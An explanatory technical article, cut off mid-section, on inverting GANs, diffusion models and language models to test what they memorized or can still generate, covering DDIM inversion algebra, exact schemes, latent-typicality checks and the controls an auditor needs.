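# Inverting generative models to find out what they learned

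## What inversion is and what an auditor asks of it

A generative model is a computer program, fitted to a large collection of examples (its training set), that takes an input and makes a new image, text or sound. Inverting the model means starting with an output, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and searching for an input that makes the model produce it. Much of the technique comes from image editing, where an editor who has found an input for a real photograph can change that input slightly to get an altered photograph. Auditors, meaning researchers, expert witnesses and others who want to establish what a model contains, treat the existence of such an input as evidence about what the model learned.

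Mathematically, a trained model is a function G whose numerical parameters, the weights, stay fixed. It takes an input x and returns an output G(x). Given a target y, inversion is the problem of making the distance between G(x) and y as small as possible:

x̂ = arg min over x of d(G(x), y)

where d is some measure of difference. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define the problem this way in a survey of one family of image generators. They trace the word to a 2016 paper by Antonia Creswell and Anil Bharath, *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016). Only x moves during the search, so whatever appears in the output and was not in x must come from G. That is the whole appeal of the method for an auditor.

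A failed search is harder to interpret, because it may have settled on a mediocre input when a better one exists. G is usually a network of many layers, and no formula gives the best x. Failures can still be informative. In the longer version of their paper, Creswell and Bharath (2018) inverted a generator of shoe pictures, and it rebuilt a pair of red shoes without the laces. They took this as a sign that the model did not represent the difference between shoes with and without laces.

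### The models, and what a search can change

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent, into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Only the generator matters for inversion. In ordinary use, the program draws the latent at random, often from a normal distribution, whereas inversion searches over latents. A latent can be short, such as the 100 numbers that Creswell and Bharath's generators of handwritten characters take.

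A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. During training, the developers add noise to real images and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, called the starting latent, and subtracts some of the predicted noise at each step. Some versions add fresh randomness along the way, but the popular DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) procedure can run without any, so the same starting latent always leads to the same image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) studies the simplest form of inversion, which is recovering the starting latent directly from an image's pixels, whether or not the model made the image.

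Many diffusion systems work on a compressed version of the image. The encoder of a separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), shrinks an image to a smaller array of numbers. The diffusion model does its denoising on this array, and the VAE's decoder turns the result back into an image. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) examined Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which the array has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers. The starting latent has the same number.

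Text-to-image models also take a written prompt, which another network converts into vectors. A search can therefore change the starting latent, the words of the prompt, or the vectors. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that search for word sequences and attacks that optimize a vector. Its own method leaves the prompt empty and searches only over the starting latent.

An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these:

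P(y | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the prompt fully determines the output. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Given the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the model continues with the verbatim text of the first Harry Potter book. If the program samples tokens at random instead, the same prompt can produce different outputs, so the search is for an input that gives y a high probability. The search usually varies the prompt. Someone with access to the model's internals can also replace a token with a learned input vector, which matches no real word, and adjust its numbers directly.

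### How close is the match?

For images, four measures recur:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts that error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value. Higher is better. At 25 decibels, which Rusanovsky and colleagues count as high quality, the typical pixel is off by about 6% of the full range.
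- Perceptual distance compares how an image-recognition network responds internally to the two pictures. LPIPS is the common version, and lower means more alike.
- A classifier's verdict is the answer of a recognition network to a question such as whether the reconstruction shows a church.

For text, an exact match or the probability of the target does the same job.

PSNR measures how closely a reconstruction matches a particular picture, whereas a classifier checks only whether it shows the right kind of thing, such as a church. Creswell and Bharath argue that if the aim is to understand the generator, no other pretrained network should help steer the search, because it brings in information of its own. Using one afterwards to evaluate the result seems safer, though the evaluation then depends on how good that network is.

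### Four questions an auditor may be asking

Inversion can bear on at least four questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

- Was this item in the training set?
- Can the model reproduce it?
- Does the model have an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out?
- Which model made this item?

Being in the training set is membership. Memorization is something more: the model stores the particular item, so that someone can get it back from much less information than the item contains. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point out, a model cannot have memorized what it never saw, so memorization implies membership. The reverse does not hold, and failure to get a text out of a model is no evidence that the text was absent from its training set. (They count close variants as members too, since a model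 that saw the same passage with one comma changed has seen the passage.)

A picture can be a member of the training set without the model reproducing it. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. After training on 200 pictures, a model produced near-copies in 401 of 500 samples, covering 128 of the 200. After training on all 50,000, a model produced no near-copy of any of the 2,000 training pictures they checked.

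Courts have reason to care about the distinction, since Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. Developers concede that they copied works to train on them, and defend that copying as fair use. Whether the finished model itself contains a copy is a separate question. A German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs at issue. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares a comedian who studies tapes of the greats with one who tells their jokes.

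An auditor can test a model for hidden abilities without using an item from its training data. Suppose a developer alters an image model so that it no longer draws nudity on request, which is called concept erasure. An auditor may want to know whether some other input could still make the model draw it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore use "memory" for anything the model can generate, whether it comes from a training picture or from generalization. Even a photograph taken after the model was trained can serve as a target, so recovering a target does not show that it was in the training data.

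*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) separates asking which model produced a given text from asking what data a model memorized. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) found that every generator they examined could rebuild its own images essentially verbatim. A near-perfect reconstruction may therefore mean that the model made the image, and an auditor looking for training data could easily mistake that image for a memorized one.

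The term "inversion" can also cause confusion, because in the privacy literature a "model inversion attack" usually targets a classifier, a model that takes in an image and returns a category. The attacker picks a category, such as one person's name in a face-recognition system, and searches for an image that the classifier assigns to it with high confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as an average of the features that characterize the class, and stresses that it neither reproduces a specific training image nor settles whether a given record was in the training set. A later survey, *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), also finds that such attacks usually recover representative examples or attributes. However, *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer,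 2025) uses "model inversion" for recovering training samples from a generative model. An auditor using inversion already has the item and looks for the input that would generate it.

### The copying machine

The basic inference is that if some input makes a model produce y, the model knows y. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) builds on this inference to define a language model as knowing a string if some prompt makes that string the model's most likely continuation.

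A photocopier is a machine for which G(x) = x. Whatever target y the auditor picks, the input x = y reproduces it without error. The photocopier therefore passes every test of this kind, yet it has learned nothing, since all the information in the output was already in the input.

Many language models will repeat a sentence when told to, as Carlini and colleagues themselves noted. By their definition, such a model then knows any sentence that someone types. Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public. They asked it to repeat 3,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 3,000 from entries newer than that data. It reproduced 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of the others. An auditor who tried only the training passages would have found a 70% success rate, which would have been no evidence that the model had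 memorized them.

An image generator can do something close to repeating its input, even though nobody instructs it to. The starting latent of a diffusion model has as many numbers as the compressed image, so it has room for the whole target. Xiang and colleagues found that an unconstrained search could make even a randomly initialized diffusion model produce a recognizable version of the target. That model had no training, so the result could not have come from knowledge of the picture.

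### Three ways to repair the inference

One remedy is to restrict the input. If the input is too small to encode the target, the model must have supplied the rest. Carlini and colleagues kept to short prompts for this reason, and Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorized only when a prompt with fewer tokens than the text elicits it. A counting argument supports this approach. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of length k, so under greedy decoding they can produce at most Vᵏ of the Vⁿ possible texts of length n, which is a tiny fraction when k is well below n.

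But sensible English is a tiny fraction of all token sequences too, and a model that has only learned English will favor it. A short prompt therefore shows that the model contributed something to the output, but not that it stored a copy. Schwarzschild and colleagues set aside as a gray area cases like the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which produces a very long output from a few tokens.

An image generator's latent has a fixed number of values, so the corresponding requirement is that it look like one the model would draw at random, with a typical norm and no visible structure. Creswell and Bharath add a term to the search that penalizes improbable latents. But a highly probable latent can still be atypical. Under a normal distribution, the most probable latent is all zeros, which the model would never draw, while nearly all random latents of 16,384 numbers have a norm close to √16,384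 = 128. Xiang and colleagues found that the spurious solutions have norms far below what would be expected from diffusion, and they penalize that collapse. Requiring typicality rules out some ways of cheating, but it doesn't cap how much information the latent carries, because the search can still adjust all 16,384 numbers.

Another remedy is to run the same search on data the model cannot have learned. Webster and colleagues do this with images, comparing reconstruction errors on training pictures with errors on pictures they held back. For text, Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B (before instruction training) 50 tokens from a Wikipedia entry and checked whether it continued with the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of passages from entries written after the training cutoff, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was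 just predictable prose. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, a much larger relative gap.

The result depends on how well the two sets match. When Majhi and Bagchi scored control images, which the model had not memorized, against random images, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365. They attribute this to semantic leakage, meaning that an image generated from a caption will resemble that caption's photograph more than it resembles a random one, whether or not the model copied it. Controls can also contain training data by accident. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel too recent for Llama 3.1's training data, as a control for *The Hunger Games*. They had to remove passages first because the newer book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

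The remaining option is to keep the target and change the model. The easiest control is an untrained network, which tests whether the search could have succeeded without anything learned in training. This is a weak control because an untrained network also lacks any general sense of what faces or buildings look like. A much better control is a model trained the same way but without the item in question. Counterfactual memorization, a definition that Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss, is the average performance on y across models trained with y minus the average across models trained without it. They judge it impractical for legal use because it requires training many large models from scratch.

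The control an auditor needs depends on the question. For memorization of a particular text or picture, the most practical control is usually a set of matched items from outside the training set. For the origin of an image, the natural control is other generators. For an erased concept, such as churches, the control must be a model that never had the ability to draw it. Held-out pictures are not much help here, because reproducing any photograph of a church, seen in training or not, relies on the same ability to draw churches.

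## How an image is traced back to the noise that produces it

For a GAN, inversion is ordinary optimization. The program draws a latent z at random, runs the generator on it and measures the difference between G(z) and the target y. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, then supplies the gradient, which gives for each number in z how fast the difference would grow if that number went up slightly. The program moves every number a small distance the other way:

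z ← z − η · ∇d(G(z), y)

Here η sets the size of the move. The program repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. Since the search only makes moves that improve the match, it can get stuck at a latent where every small change makes the match worse, as happens in practice with some GANs. The usual precaution is to run the search from several random starts and keep the best result.

The alternative is to train a second network, an encoder, to estimate the latent directly from the image. Developers can easily make training examples by sampling latents and generating an image from each, then train the encoder to recover the latents. They can also train the encoder on photographs and score it by how well the generator reconstructs each photograph from the estimated latent. A trained encoder needs only one pass per image, but its estimate tends to be rough, so many methods use it as the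 starting point for a gradient search.

Anyone can check an auditor's latent by running the generator on it and comparing the output with the original image, so a success means much the same whichever method found the latent. But a failure can depend on the method, because an encoder that wasn't trained on a certain kind of image may predict a poor latent for it even if the generator can reproduce the image well.

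### Running a diffusion model backwards

Gradient search works on a diffusion model in principle, but generating a single image typically takes around 50 passes through a large network, and the gradient has to be computed back through all of them. Rusanovsky and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for current models. Practical methods instead undo the denoising one step at a time.

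Write z_0 for the clean image (or its compressed version), z_T for the starting latent and z_t for the stages between. Each stage has a cumulative signal coefficient ᾱ_t, which is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. During training, the noisy version of an image is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

and the network's prediction of that noise is ε(z_t, t). A DDIM sampling step uses the prediction twice. It first works out what the clean image would be if the prediction were right:

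ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

It then adds the same predicted noise back, in the smaller amount that belongs to the next stage:

z_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) · ε(z_t, t)

The step involves no randomness, so it is natural to try to solve it for z_t. The algebra takes one line, and Xiang and colleagues write the result as

z_t = C₁ · z_(t−1) + C₂ · ε(z_t, t)

with C₁ = √(ᾱ_t / ᾱ_(t−1)) and C₂ = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − C₁ · √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)).

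This equation is exact, but z_t appears on both sides. Computing the noisier latent requires the network's noise prediction for that same latent, which is still unknown. Rearranging the equation can't isolate z_t, because ε is a network with millions or billions of weights.

The usual solution, called DDIM inversion, evaluates the network at the latent the program already has. Xiang and colleagues replace ε(z_t, t) with ε(z_(t−1), t−1). Other versions keep the new stage number and use ε(z_(t−1), t). Both assume that the prediction hardly changes between neighboring stages, which is reasonable when the steps are small. The program applies the formula from t = 1 up to T, and the errors accumulate. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* finds that the worst errors occur in the first inversion steps, next to the clean image, and remain even with 1,000 steps.

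### One step by hand

A case with a single number shows how large the error can be. Suppose the "images" are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25. No training is necessary here, because the best possible noise prediction has a formula:

ε(z, t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z / (0.25 · ᾱ_t + 1 − ᾱ_t)

The denominator is the variance of z_t. Now let ᾱ fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in one inversion step. That is a far bigger jump than a 50-step sampler would normally make, and it keeps the error visible. The prediction is 0.973·z at the cleaner stage and 1.131·z at the noisier one. The constants are

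C₁ = √(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.745
C₂ = 0.707 − 0.745 × 0.316 = 0.471

If z_(t−1) = 1.0, reversing the step exactly requires z_t = 0.745 + 0.471 × 1.131 · z_t, or z_t = 0.745 + 0.533 · z_t. This network is a simple formula, so we can solve the equation by hand to get z_t = 1.60.

DDIM inversion uses the prediction from the cleaner stage instead and gets 0.745 + 0.471 × 0.973 = 1.20. (The version that keeps the new stage number gets 1.28.) Running the sampler forward from 1.20 shows the resulting error. The predicted noise is 1.362 and the implied clean value is 0.341, so the step returns 0.949 × 0.341 + 0.316 × 1.362 = 0.75 instead of the target, 1.0.

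So the sampler does produce the target when it starts from 1.60. An auditor who saw only the 0.75 might blame the model for an error caused entirely by the inversion.

Fixed-point iteration removes most of the error. The program puts its current estimate of z_t into the right-hand side of the exact equation, takes the answer as its new estimate, and repeats. In this example each pass computes 0.745 + 0.533 × (current estimate):

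| Passes | Estimate of z_t | Value the sampler regenerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.204 | 0.754 |
| 1 | 1.388 | 0.869 |
| 2 | 1.485 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 1.538 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 1.565 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 1.580 | 0.989 |
| Exact solution | 1.597 | 1.000 |

Every pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.533, the slope of the right-hand side. If the slope were above 1, each pass would make the estimate worse.

### The repairs, and what each may adjust

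Nobody can know a real network's slope in advance. Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReNoise* that fixed-point iteration is not guaranteed to converge in general. They measured the equivalent of the slope on SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. It stayed below 1, but the estimates still did not approach the answer smoothly. Their method therefore runs several passes at each step and takes a weighted average of the later estimates. It also adjusts the predicted noise during inversion to look more like white noise, mainly by penalizing correlations between pixels.

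The extra passes improve reconstruction more than spending the same computation on additional steps. Garibi and colleagues inverted and regenerated 3,865 photographs, allowing each method 100 network evaluations per photograph. Plain DDIM inversion, with 50 steps each way, reached an average PSNR of 26.0 decibels. ReNoise, with 20 steps each way and three extra passes per inversion step, reached 29.9.

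Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, observed that reconstruction quality oscillates as the number of passes grows, so a badly chosen number can improve the reconstruction little or even make it worse. Their method avoids iteration. Because the original image is available, the program can calculate the error in the model's guess of the clean image at the previous inversion step. It assumes the same error at the current step, which gives an estimate of z_t without further passes.

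With a deterministic sampler, all of these methods produce a single starting latent, and the regeneration run uses only that latent and the prompt. Some other methods also use additional information from the inversion during regeneration.

Null-text inversion is the best known of them. It deals with a difficulty specific to text-to-image models, which usually predict the noise twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and then exaggerate the difference:

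ε = w · ε(prompt) + (1 − w) · ε(empty prompt)

Classifier-free guidance combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made with an empty prompt. At Stable Diffusion's default of w = 7.5, the sampler multiplies the first by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the second, which amplifies small inversion errors. *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) first runs DDIM inversion with w = 1, which gives a rough but usable path from the image to noise. It then regenerates the image at w = 7.5. At each step, it tunes the vectors that represent the empty prompt until the sampler lands as close as possible to the corresponding point on the rough path. Each step gets its own tuned vectors. Sharing one set across all steps made the reconstructions noticeably worse.

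This works very well for an editor, since the model and the user's prompt stay unchanged, but it is a problem for an auditor. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in total. Fifty tuned copies hold almost 3 million numbers, while the picture itself, at 512 × 512 pixels in three colors, has 786,432. The tuned numbers act only through the network, so they can't simply list the picture's pixels, but they can still hold a lot of information about it. Mokady and colleagues avoid methods that fine-tune the model's weights for each image, because this damages what the model had learned. An audit can't use those methods at all, because the model could learn the target image during the test.

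Samplers that add fresh noise at every step give the search another place to store information. Garibi and colleagues describe earlier methods that save a separate noise array ε_t for each step, defined as

ε_t = (z_(t−1) − φ_t · z_t − ψ_t · ε(z_t, t)) / ρ_t

where φ_t, ψ_t and ρ_t are the sampler's fixed coefficients. The formula takes whatever the network failed to predict and puts it in the saved noise. The reconstruction would therefore succeed with a network that predicted nonsense (except at the final step, where the sampler adds no noise and so has nothing to correct). ReNoise makes a gentler adjustment of the same kind when the sampler is random. In a test on SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only a few steps, this adjustment raised the average PSNR from 18.4 to 22.1 decibels, and an auditor could not credit that gain to the model.

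Algebraically exact schemes change the sampler so that each step has a true inverse. In Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, the program carries two copies of the latent, x and y, and uses each to predict the noise for the other. Written in the notation above, an inversion step is

y_t = C₁ · y_(t−1) + C₂ · ε(x_(t−1), t)
x_t = C₁ · x_(t−1) + C₂ · ε(y_t, t)

Every term on the right is known when the program needs it, so the calculation is no longer circular. The two copies tend to drift apart during generation, so the sampler also blends them slightly after each step, which is reversible too. This method needs twice as many network evaluations. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) proposes another exact scheme to reduce that number. *Rex* (2025) develops a further family of exact schemes and describes EDICT, the two-copy method, as generally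 unsuitable in practice because its accuracy improves too slowly as the steps get smaller.

In the one-number example, both copies start at 1.0, and blending leaves them unchanged because they are equal. The inversion gives y_t = 0.745 + 0.533 × 1.0 = 1.279 and then x_t = 0.745 + 0.533 × 1.279 = 1.427. Running the process forward from this pair returns exactly 1.0 for both copies. But neither 1.279 nor 1.427 is near 1.60, the latent from which the ordinary sampler would produce the target. The exact recovery also doesn't depend on how good ε is, so even a network with random weights would have returned exactly 1.0.

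EDICT's algebra guarantees a perfect reconstruction, so the reconstruction alone is not evidence of what the model learned. The same is true of any scheme whose inverse is exact by design. Any evidence must come from the recovered latents, for instance from whether EDICT's two copies are nearly equal, as they are at the start of ordinary generation.

The amount that each method hands to the regeneration run can be counted. These figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, and leave out the user's prompt:

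| Method | What regeneration receives | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion, fixed-point iteration, ReNoise with a deterministic sampler | One starting latent | 16,384 |
| EDICT | Two starting latents | 32,768 |
| A saved noise for each step | One starting latent and 49 noise arrays | about 820,000 |
| Null-text inversion | One starting latent and 50 tuned empty prompts | about 3 million |

### The limit set by the VAE, and failed searches

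Stable Diffusion's VAE loses some detail when it compresses an image. Wallace and colleagues measured this loss on 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with pixel values from −1 to 1. Passing a photograph through the VAE alone gave a mean squared error of 0.015. EDICT's error was also 0.015, so practically all of it came from the VAE. DDIM inversion without guidance had an error of 0.030 at 50 steps and 0.023 at 200.

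An error of 0.015 on that scale corresponds to a PSNR of about 24 decibels. That is slightly below the 25 that Rusanovsky and colleagues count as high quality, so even a perfect diffusion inversion of an average MS-COCO photograph might fall short of their threshold. Smoother pictures can score higher. In their tests on the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, average PSNR ranged from 27.6 for Van Gogh paintings, which are full of brushstrokes, to 34.2 for nudes. A low score may therefore reflect the picture's texture more than the model's knowledge of the picture.

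The limit is a little less strict than it looks, because the encoder's output isn't necessarily the best array for the decoder. A program can instead search for the array directly, as Rusanovsky and colleagues do in one experiment, with 3,000 optimization steps per image. Either way, a reconstruction is best compared with what the VAE achieves by itself. The VAE handles pictures of every kind, so fine detail in a reconstruction is poor evidence about the diffusion model.

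A reconstruction that falls well short of the VAE's does not necessarily mean that the model cannot make the picture, because the error also depends on the inversion method and its settings. When Wallace and colleagues inverted the same photographs with captions and full guidance, the error of DDIM inversion rose to 0.420, while EDICT's stayed at 0.015, though the network was the same. Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted one photograph of a church with ReNoise and got 26.3 decibels with five passes per step, but only 16.9 with ten. With a cutoff of 25 decibels, these two settings would have led to opposite conclusions about whether the model can make the picture.

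*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* tests solving each inversion step by gradient descent, searching for the z_t that the sampler turns into z_(t−1). This beats every other method on the first step, which starts from the clean image, but gives highly inaccurate results on all later steps. The authors could not establish why, but they suspect that noise in the target makes the optimization harder.

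There is also a theoretical reason to expect that an input exists. As the steps become smaller, DDIM sampling approaches the solution of an ordinary differential equation. If the network's predictions vary smoothly, as they normally do, this equation can be run in either direction, and each endpoint has exactly one starting point. In that limit, every possible array has a starting latent, whether it depicts a church or television static, even if the network is untrained. Since an input is almost guaranteed to exist, it is more useful to ask what kind of latent the inversion has found.

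### Judging the recovered latent

In ordinary use, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws each of the k = 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers in the starting latent independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each number averages 1, so the squared norm ‖z‖² averages 16,384 and the norm is close to √16,384 = 128. The square of a standard normal number has variance 2, so the standard deviation of ‖z‖² is √(2 × 16,384), or about 181. Dividing this by 2 × 128 gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the norm itself, so nearly every random latent has a norm between 126 and 130.

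Papers often report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) instead, for which lower means more probable:

NLL(z) = (k/2) · ln(2π) + ‖z‖²/2

The first term is a constant, 15,056, and the second averages 8,192, so their sum has a mean of about 23,250. The standard deviation of the sum is half of 181, or about 90. Rusanovsky and colleagues derive the same distribution, with the mean rounded to 23,300.

The all-zero latent has an NLL of 15,056, about 90 standard deviations below the average draw. The program still never draws anything like it, because the region near zero has so little volume. Moving inward from the typical norm of 128 to 64 multiplies the probability density by about e^6,144, but halving the radius in 16,384 dimensions divides the available volume by 2^16,384, or about e^11,357. The chance of drawing a latent with a norm below 64 is therefore less than 1 in 10^2,263. Similarly, if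 a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 16,384 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is too improbable to ever come up in practice.

Latents near zero do not appear in training, so a model does not learn to handle them. Rusanovsky and colleagues rescaled one random latent to several norms and generated an image from each with the prompt "cat". At norm zero, where the likelihood is highest, the image was poor. A low NLL therefore doesn't show that a latent is good. A recovered latent should have an NLL near 23,250, and a value far below that is as suspicious as one far above. Inversion itself can make the NLL too low. Rusanovsky and colleagues saw it drop sharply when ReNoise ran for too many passes. Xiang and colleagues constrain the size of the latent along the whole path for a similar reason.

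Recovered latents often fail the test mildly. When Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted real photographs, the distributions of the latents' NLLs differed visibly from that of random draws, so they use the score only to compare groups of photographs.

Another weakness of the NLL is that it depends on the latent only through its norm. A latent with the outline of a church drawn in it, rescaled to a norm of 128, would get the same score as pure noise, so an auditor has to check for structure separately.

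*There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) made that check on images that the models had generated themselves, so the true starting latents were known. It averaged the 20 strongest correlations between values in each 8 × 8 pixel patch. For random noise, the result was about 0.04 in every model. For latents from DDIM inversion, it was 0.16 in SDXL and 0.50 in DeepFloyd IF, a model that works directly on pixels. In one model trained on faces it was 0.045, close to the value for random noise. The shapes of the original objects were visible in DeepFloyd IF's latents, and in some other models they appeared once the true noise was subtracted.

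Where the image is plain, as in a clear sky, the latent varies too little. Random noise has a standard deviation of 1, but in DiT, an image model trained on the ImageNet collection, the latents' values had a standard deviation of 0.43 in plain regions and 0.54 elsewhere. In the one-number example, the approximate latent, 1.20, is also too small, a quarter closer to zero than the correct one.

Staniszewski and colleagues trace the problem to the first tenth of the inversion steps. In a test that used fewer steps, replacing the first 4% of them with random noise lowered the correlations in DeepFloyd IF from 0.64 to 0.05, the same as for noise, while the average reconstruction error stayed at 0.07. So an outline in a recovered latent may come from a poor inversion method, and an auditor should try a better one before dismissing the result. But the model could still reconstruct the picture from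 the cleaned latents, so they still contained information about it in a form that the correlation test does not detect.

These measurements don't directly cover photographs, which have no true starting latent for comparison. Inversion seems unlikely to work better on photographs than on generated images, since a photograph may not resemble anything the model would produce.

Reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of whether the recovered latent is correct. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* tested this with a model trained on celebrity faces, using images that the model had generated. A fixed-point method rebuilt the images almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00002. But the error in the latent was 0.88, only slightly better than the error of about 1.0 that a latent of all zeros would have given. A hybrid method, which used gradient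 descent for the first step and fixed-point iteration for the rest, rebuilt the images equally well and reduced the latent error to 0.24. The paper also generated images from the point midway between the true latent and the recovered one. With the fixed-point method, these images were often corrupted, so the two latents were not simply nearby points that produce the same face.

### One latent, or a share of all latents

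Suppose that an auditor recovers a latent with a norm of 128, no visible structure and a near-perfect reconstruction. This does not show that the model is likely to produce the picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues describe such latents as likely, which is true in the sense that each is about as probable as any other latent the program might draw, but the chance of drawing any particular one is extremely small. Even if the model produced the picture from every latent whose 16,384 numbers had the right signs, whatever their sizes, the chance of a random draw producing it would be 1 in 2^16,384, or about 1 in 10^4,932.

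How often a picture appears depends on how many latents lead to it. If the generator is a smooth, reversible function, the relation is exact:

density of the image = density of its latent × how strongly the generator squeezes the space around that latent

In the worked example, the sampling step shrinks every interval of latents to 0.626 of its length, so the density rises by a factor of 1.6. The NLL measures only the first of the two terms, but memorization would show up in the second, since latents from a wide region lead to a memorized picture. In Majhi and Bagchi's model trained on 200 pictures, most random latents led to near-copies, so sampling revealed the memorization without inversion.

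Finding several latents for the same picture doesn't settle the matter either. Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for at least ten per image. For each one, they took the compressed version of an unrelated photograph, adjusted it until the VAE's decoder produced the target, and then inverted the result. In one test the new latents lay about 152 units from the one that direct inversion had found. Two random latents would be about 128 × √2 = 181 apart, so the new latents were quite far from the original one. The reconstructions were less faithful, though. For churches, the unaltered model's average fell from 28.7 to 23.0 decibels. Some of the variety must also come from the VAE, since the procedure starts by finding different arrays that the decoder turns into nearly the same picture. In any case, ten points make up a zero share of a 16,384-dimensional space.

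To estimate what share of latents produce a certain kind of image, the auditor has to draw latents at random, generate an image from each and count the hits. A hit might be a near-copy of a certain photograph, or any image that a classifier labels as a church. If 1,000 draws produce no hits, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws). This limit applies only to the prompt used in the test. A test of this size also can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Inversion can't distinguish them either, because it can find a latent that produces a hit in both cases.

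## How well models reconstruct images unlike their training data

*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) compared how well StyleGAN, a GAN trained on a large collection of high-quality photographs of human faces, reconstructs faces and cars. Cars are out-of-distribution for this model, meaning that they resemble nothing in its training set. If reconstruction fidelity measured what a model had learned, StyleGAN would reconstruct faces well and cars badly.

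StyleGAN first uses a small network to turn its random latent, a list of 512 numbers, into a second list of 512 numbers. The generator then feeds the second list into each of its 18 layers. Abdal and colleagues searched the space of these second lists, which they call W, and an enlarged space, W+, in which each layer gets its own list, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

Their 25 targets came from five classes: faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Each search took 5,000 gradient steps and minimized the sum of the mean squared pixel error and a perceptual distance. Searching W directly gave no reasonable results. Searching W+ gave recognizable reconstructions of every class:

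| Targets | Mean loss | Distance of the latent from that of the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.7 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.9 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.8 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.5 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.6 |

All these searches started from the latent of the average face. Starting from random points instead made little difference, lowering the loss for cars to 1.269 and raising it for faces to 0.351.

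Faces come out best on average, and their latents lie closest to the average face. But the loss is a poor guide to whether a picture resembles the training data. Abdal and colleagues included cats, dogs and paintings because they share the overall structure of a human face, and cars because they don't. Yet the paintings had a far higher loss than the cars, perhaps because they contain more fine texture. When the researchers moved a face 140 pixels to the right, its loss was 0.782, slightly above the average for cats. When they removed the eyes from a face, the generator reproduced it without eyes, and the loss was only 0.271, below the average for intact faces.

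Abdal and colleagues ran the same search on a StyleGAN with random weights, in both W and W+, and concluded that good reconstructions need the learned weights. They based this on the pictures and give no losses for these runs. But this control is weak here too, because a network trained on faces can learn a great deal that helps it draw a car, such as edges, shading and smooth surfaces.

### Blending two reconstructions

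Abdal and colleagues found better evidence by looking at latents that the search had not optimized. Given the latents w₁ and w₂ of two reconstructed pictures, they generated images from the points between them:

w = λ · w₁ + (1 − λ) · w₂, with λ between 0 and 1

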